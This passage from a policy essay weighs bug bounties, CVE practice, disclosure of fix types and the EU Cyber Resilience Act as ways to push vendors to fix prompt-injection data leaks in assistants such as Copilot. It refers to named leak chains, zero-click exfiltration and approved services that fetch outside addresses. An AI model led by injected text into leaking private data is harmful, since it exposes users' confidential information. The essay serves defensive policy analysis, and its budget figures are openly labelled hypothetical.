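Bounties are a cheap way to find flaws. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined three years of payments for two web browsers. Google paid about $580,000 for 501 flaws in Chrome, and Mozilla paid about $570,000 for 190 in Firefox. These made up roughly a quarter of the flaws the two companies patched and announced in that period. The study concluded that both programs compared well with the cost of hiring full-time researchers. This probably also holds for assistants, where outsiders found every leak in the table above. But the result only concerns finding flaws, and a program can be good value even if it keeps finding the same weakness.

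Android shows that a vendor can pay for individual flaws and still address their root cause. For years Google paid for individual memory errors, a large family of mistakes in how programs use a computer's memory. It kept paying for them after it began writing new Android code in languages that prevent most of them. *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (Vander Stoep and Rebert, 2024) reports that memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024. But Google had a mature alternative and applied it mostly to new code, so it did not have to rebuild the whole system first. The alternatives for assistants, such as CaMeL, are much newer and limit what the product can do.

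### A hypothetical budget

A rough calculation shows why bounties alone are unlikely to justify the cost of a redesign. The figures are invented, except for the $12,000 award, which matches the likely maximum for a zero-click leak from consumer Copilot. Suppose a vendor receives ten eligible reports a year about its assistant.

| Yearly cost | Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Bounties | 10 reports at $12,000 | $120,000 |
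| Repairs | 10 point fixes, each taking 3 engineers 4 weeks at $6,000 a week | $720,000 |
| Total | | $840,000 |

A redesign that takes 40 engineers 78 weeks costs $18.72 million at the same rate. If it prevents 80% of the leaks, it saves $672,000 a year and pays for itself in almost 28 years. Doubling every bounty only shortens that to about 24 years. For the redesign to break even in five years on these savings, the vendor would have to pay $396,000 per report, 33 times the assumed award.

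More reports would change the result faster than higher awards would. At 60 reports a year, the vendor spends about $5 million on bounties and repairs, and the redesign pays for itself in under five years. AI agents that search for leaks could plausibly produce that many reports, although AI may also make each repair cheaper, which would weaken the effect.

The calculation so far leaves out the two largest items, breach losses and lost sales. Suppose the ten-report vendor also faces a 5% chance each year of a real breach that would cost it $80 million. That adds an expected cost of $4 million a year, so the redesign pays for itself in just under five years. But if the safer assistant can do less and the vendor loses $5 million a year in sales as a result, the redesign never pays for itself.

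On these assumptions, the decision depends on breaches and sales, and the bounty table hardly affects it. The vendor also bears only part of the harm from a breach. If a customer's merger plans leak, for example, the customer suffers most of the harm, and the vendor may lose little beyond some goodwill. The vendor's $80 million could therefore be a small part of the total damage, and a redesign that is worthwhile overall might still be a poor investment for the vendor.

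### Rewards for a whole class of leaks

One proposal is to pay more for a report that covers a whole class of leaks. Every vendor already knows that prompt injection exists as a class, so reporting that Copilot mixes trusted and untrusted text would deserve no money. A list of every approved Microsoft service that fetches outside addresses would deserve a large reward, because it might have prevented the first ReLeak chain. Microsoft's rule allowing up to ten awards for variants of a flaw partly does this, but it rewards researchers for the number of separate repairs needed. A class reward should instead pay them for showing that one repair would cover all the variants.

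Vendors could also pay for defences, as Microsoft did in 2012 when its BlueHat Prize gave Vasilis Pappas $200,000 for a method of detecting a common kind of memory attack. A similar prize for assistants could require entrants to keep a mailbox usable while outsiders try to extract its contents. Judges would have to let the attackers adapt to each entry to avoid repeating the mistake that *The Attacker Moves Second* exposed. This seems the most promising use of bounty money because it rewards people for developing a structural fix, although it can't make the vendor adopt the winning entry.

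### CVEs for design flaws

A CVE number for the design itself would stay open until the vendor changed the design. Customers would then see that the underlying flaw remained after the vendor repaired the individual ones. The CVE rules don't require a fix to exist before a flaw gets a number.

However, almost every assistant that reads both private data and strangers' text would qualify. A security team would receive a permanent alert for each one, with no patch to install and no date for a fix, and would soon learn to ignore them. Vendors could make a more modest change by naming related CVEs in each record. If the record for ReLeak's Bing route mentioned SearchLeak, and SearchLeak's mentioned EchoLeak, readers could see the pattern without help from a researcher's blog. But vendors would have to do this voluntarily, and they have little reason to disclose the connection.

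### Disclosing the type of fix

Vendors could publish whether they fixed a leak by adding a filter rule, closing a channel, restricting which data the assistant may combine, or training the model further. Outsiders now have to guess. TechRadar could only speculate about how Microsoft fixed CoSnitch. Rehberger found that Copilot now blocked one of his documents and inferred that Microsoft had added input filtering. The CVSS vectors for SearchLeak and Copirate 365 both list an "official fix", a value that covers anything from a one-line code change to a rebuilt product.

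Disclosing the broad category of a fix gives away much less than describing it in detail. TechRadar suggested that keeping Microsoft's CoSnitch fix hidden may be for the best, and a detailed description could help someone get around it. But an attacker who learns that Microsoft "restricted a channel" still has to find another one, and would have tried anyway. A customer who saw "new filter rule" four times in a row could reasonably ask when the vendor planned to do something else, or could restrict the assistant's access to outside email in the meantime.

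Of the four remedies, this one would cost the least and could start immediately. It would be less effective if vendors described every repair in the most favorable terms, so researchers would have to retest products after a patch, as Rehberger did, to keep the descriptions accurate.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets security duties for products with digital elements, including software. Its reporting duties apply from September 11, 2026. A manufacturer that learns attackers are actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours and send a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must send a final report within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available.

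Whether the law covers a hosted assistant depends on how people use it. The law covers a manufacturer's remote processing if a product needs that processing to perform one of its functions. Copilot in the desktop version of Word probably qualifies, because Word is a product and its Copilot features need Microsoft's servers. The Copilot phone app probably qualifies too. An assistant that people reach only through a website is much less likely to qualify, since the law generally doesn't treat a standalone online service as a product. The law could therefore apply to a leak in one version of Copilot but not to the same leak in another.

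Even for covered versions, the reporting duties would not have applied to the leaks in the table. The duties apply only when there is evidence that a malicious attacker has exploited the flaw, and these leaks were researchers' demonstrations with no known victims. The duties also concern speed, so they have the same limitation as disclosure deadlines.

Other parts of the act come closer to the root cause. From December 11, 2027, manufacturers must design products to limit their attack surface (the places where an attacker can get in or take data out) and to reduce the effect of incidents. They must also publish information about vulnerabilities they have fixed. A regulator could ask why an assistant needs to combine a stranger's email with internal files, or why an approved service will contact any address it is given. The largest fines are €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover,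 whichever is higher. For a company of Microsoft's size, 2.5% would be billions, which would change the hypothetical budget far more than any bounty.

Regulators may not read the design duties that way. The act requires security appropriate to the risk, not the removal of every weakness, so Microsoft could argue that layered filters are appropriate when no model can reliably separate instructions from data. A regulator could cite CaMeL or FIDES in response, but it would first have to show that such a design works outside a test environment. Products on the market before the 2027 date are exempt from the design duties unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them. Copilot changes so often that it may not keep this exemption for long.
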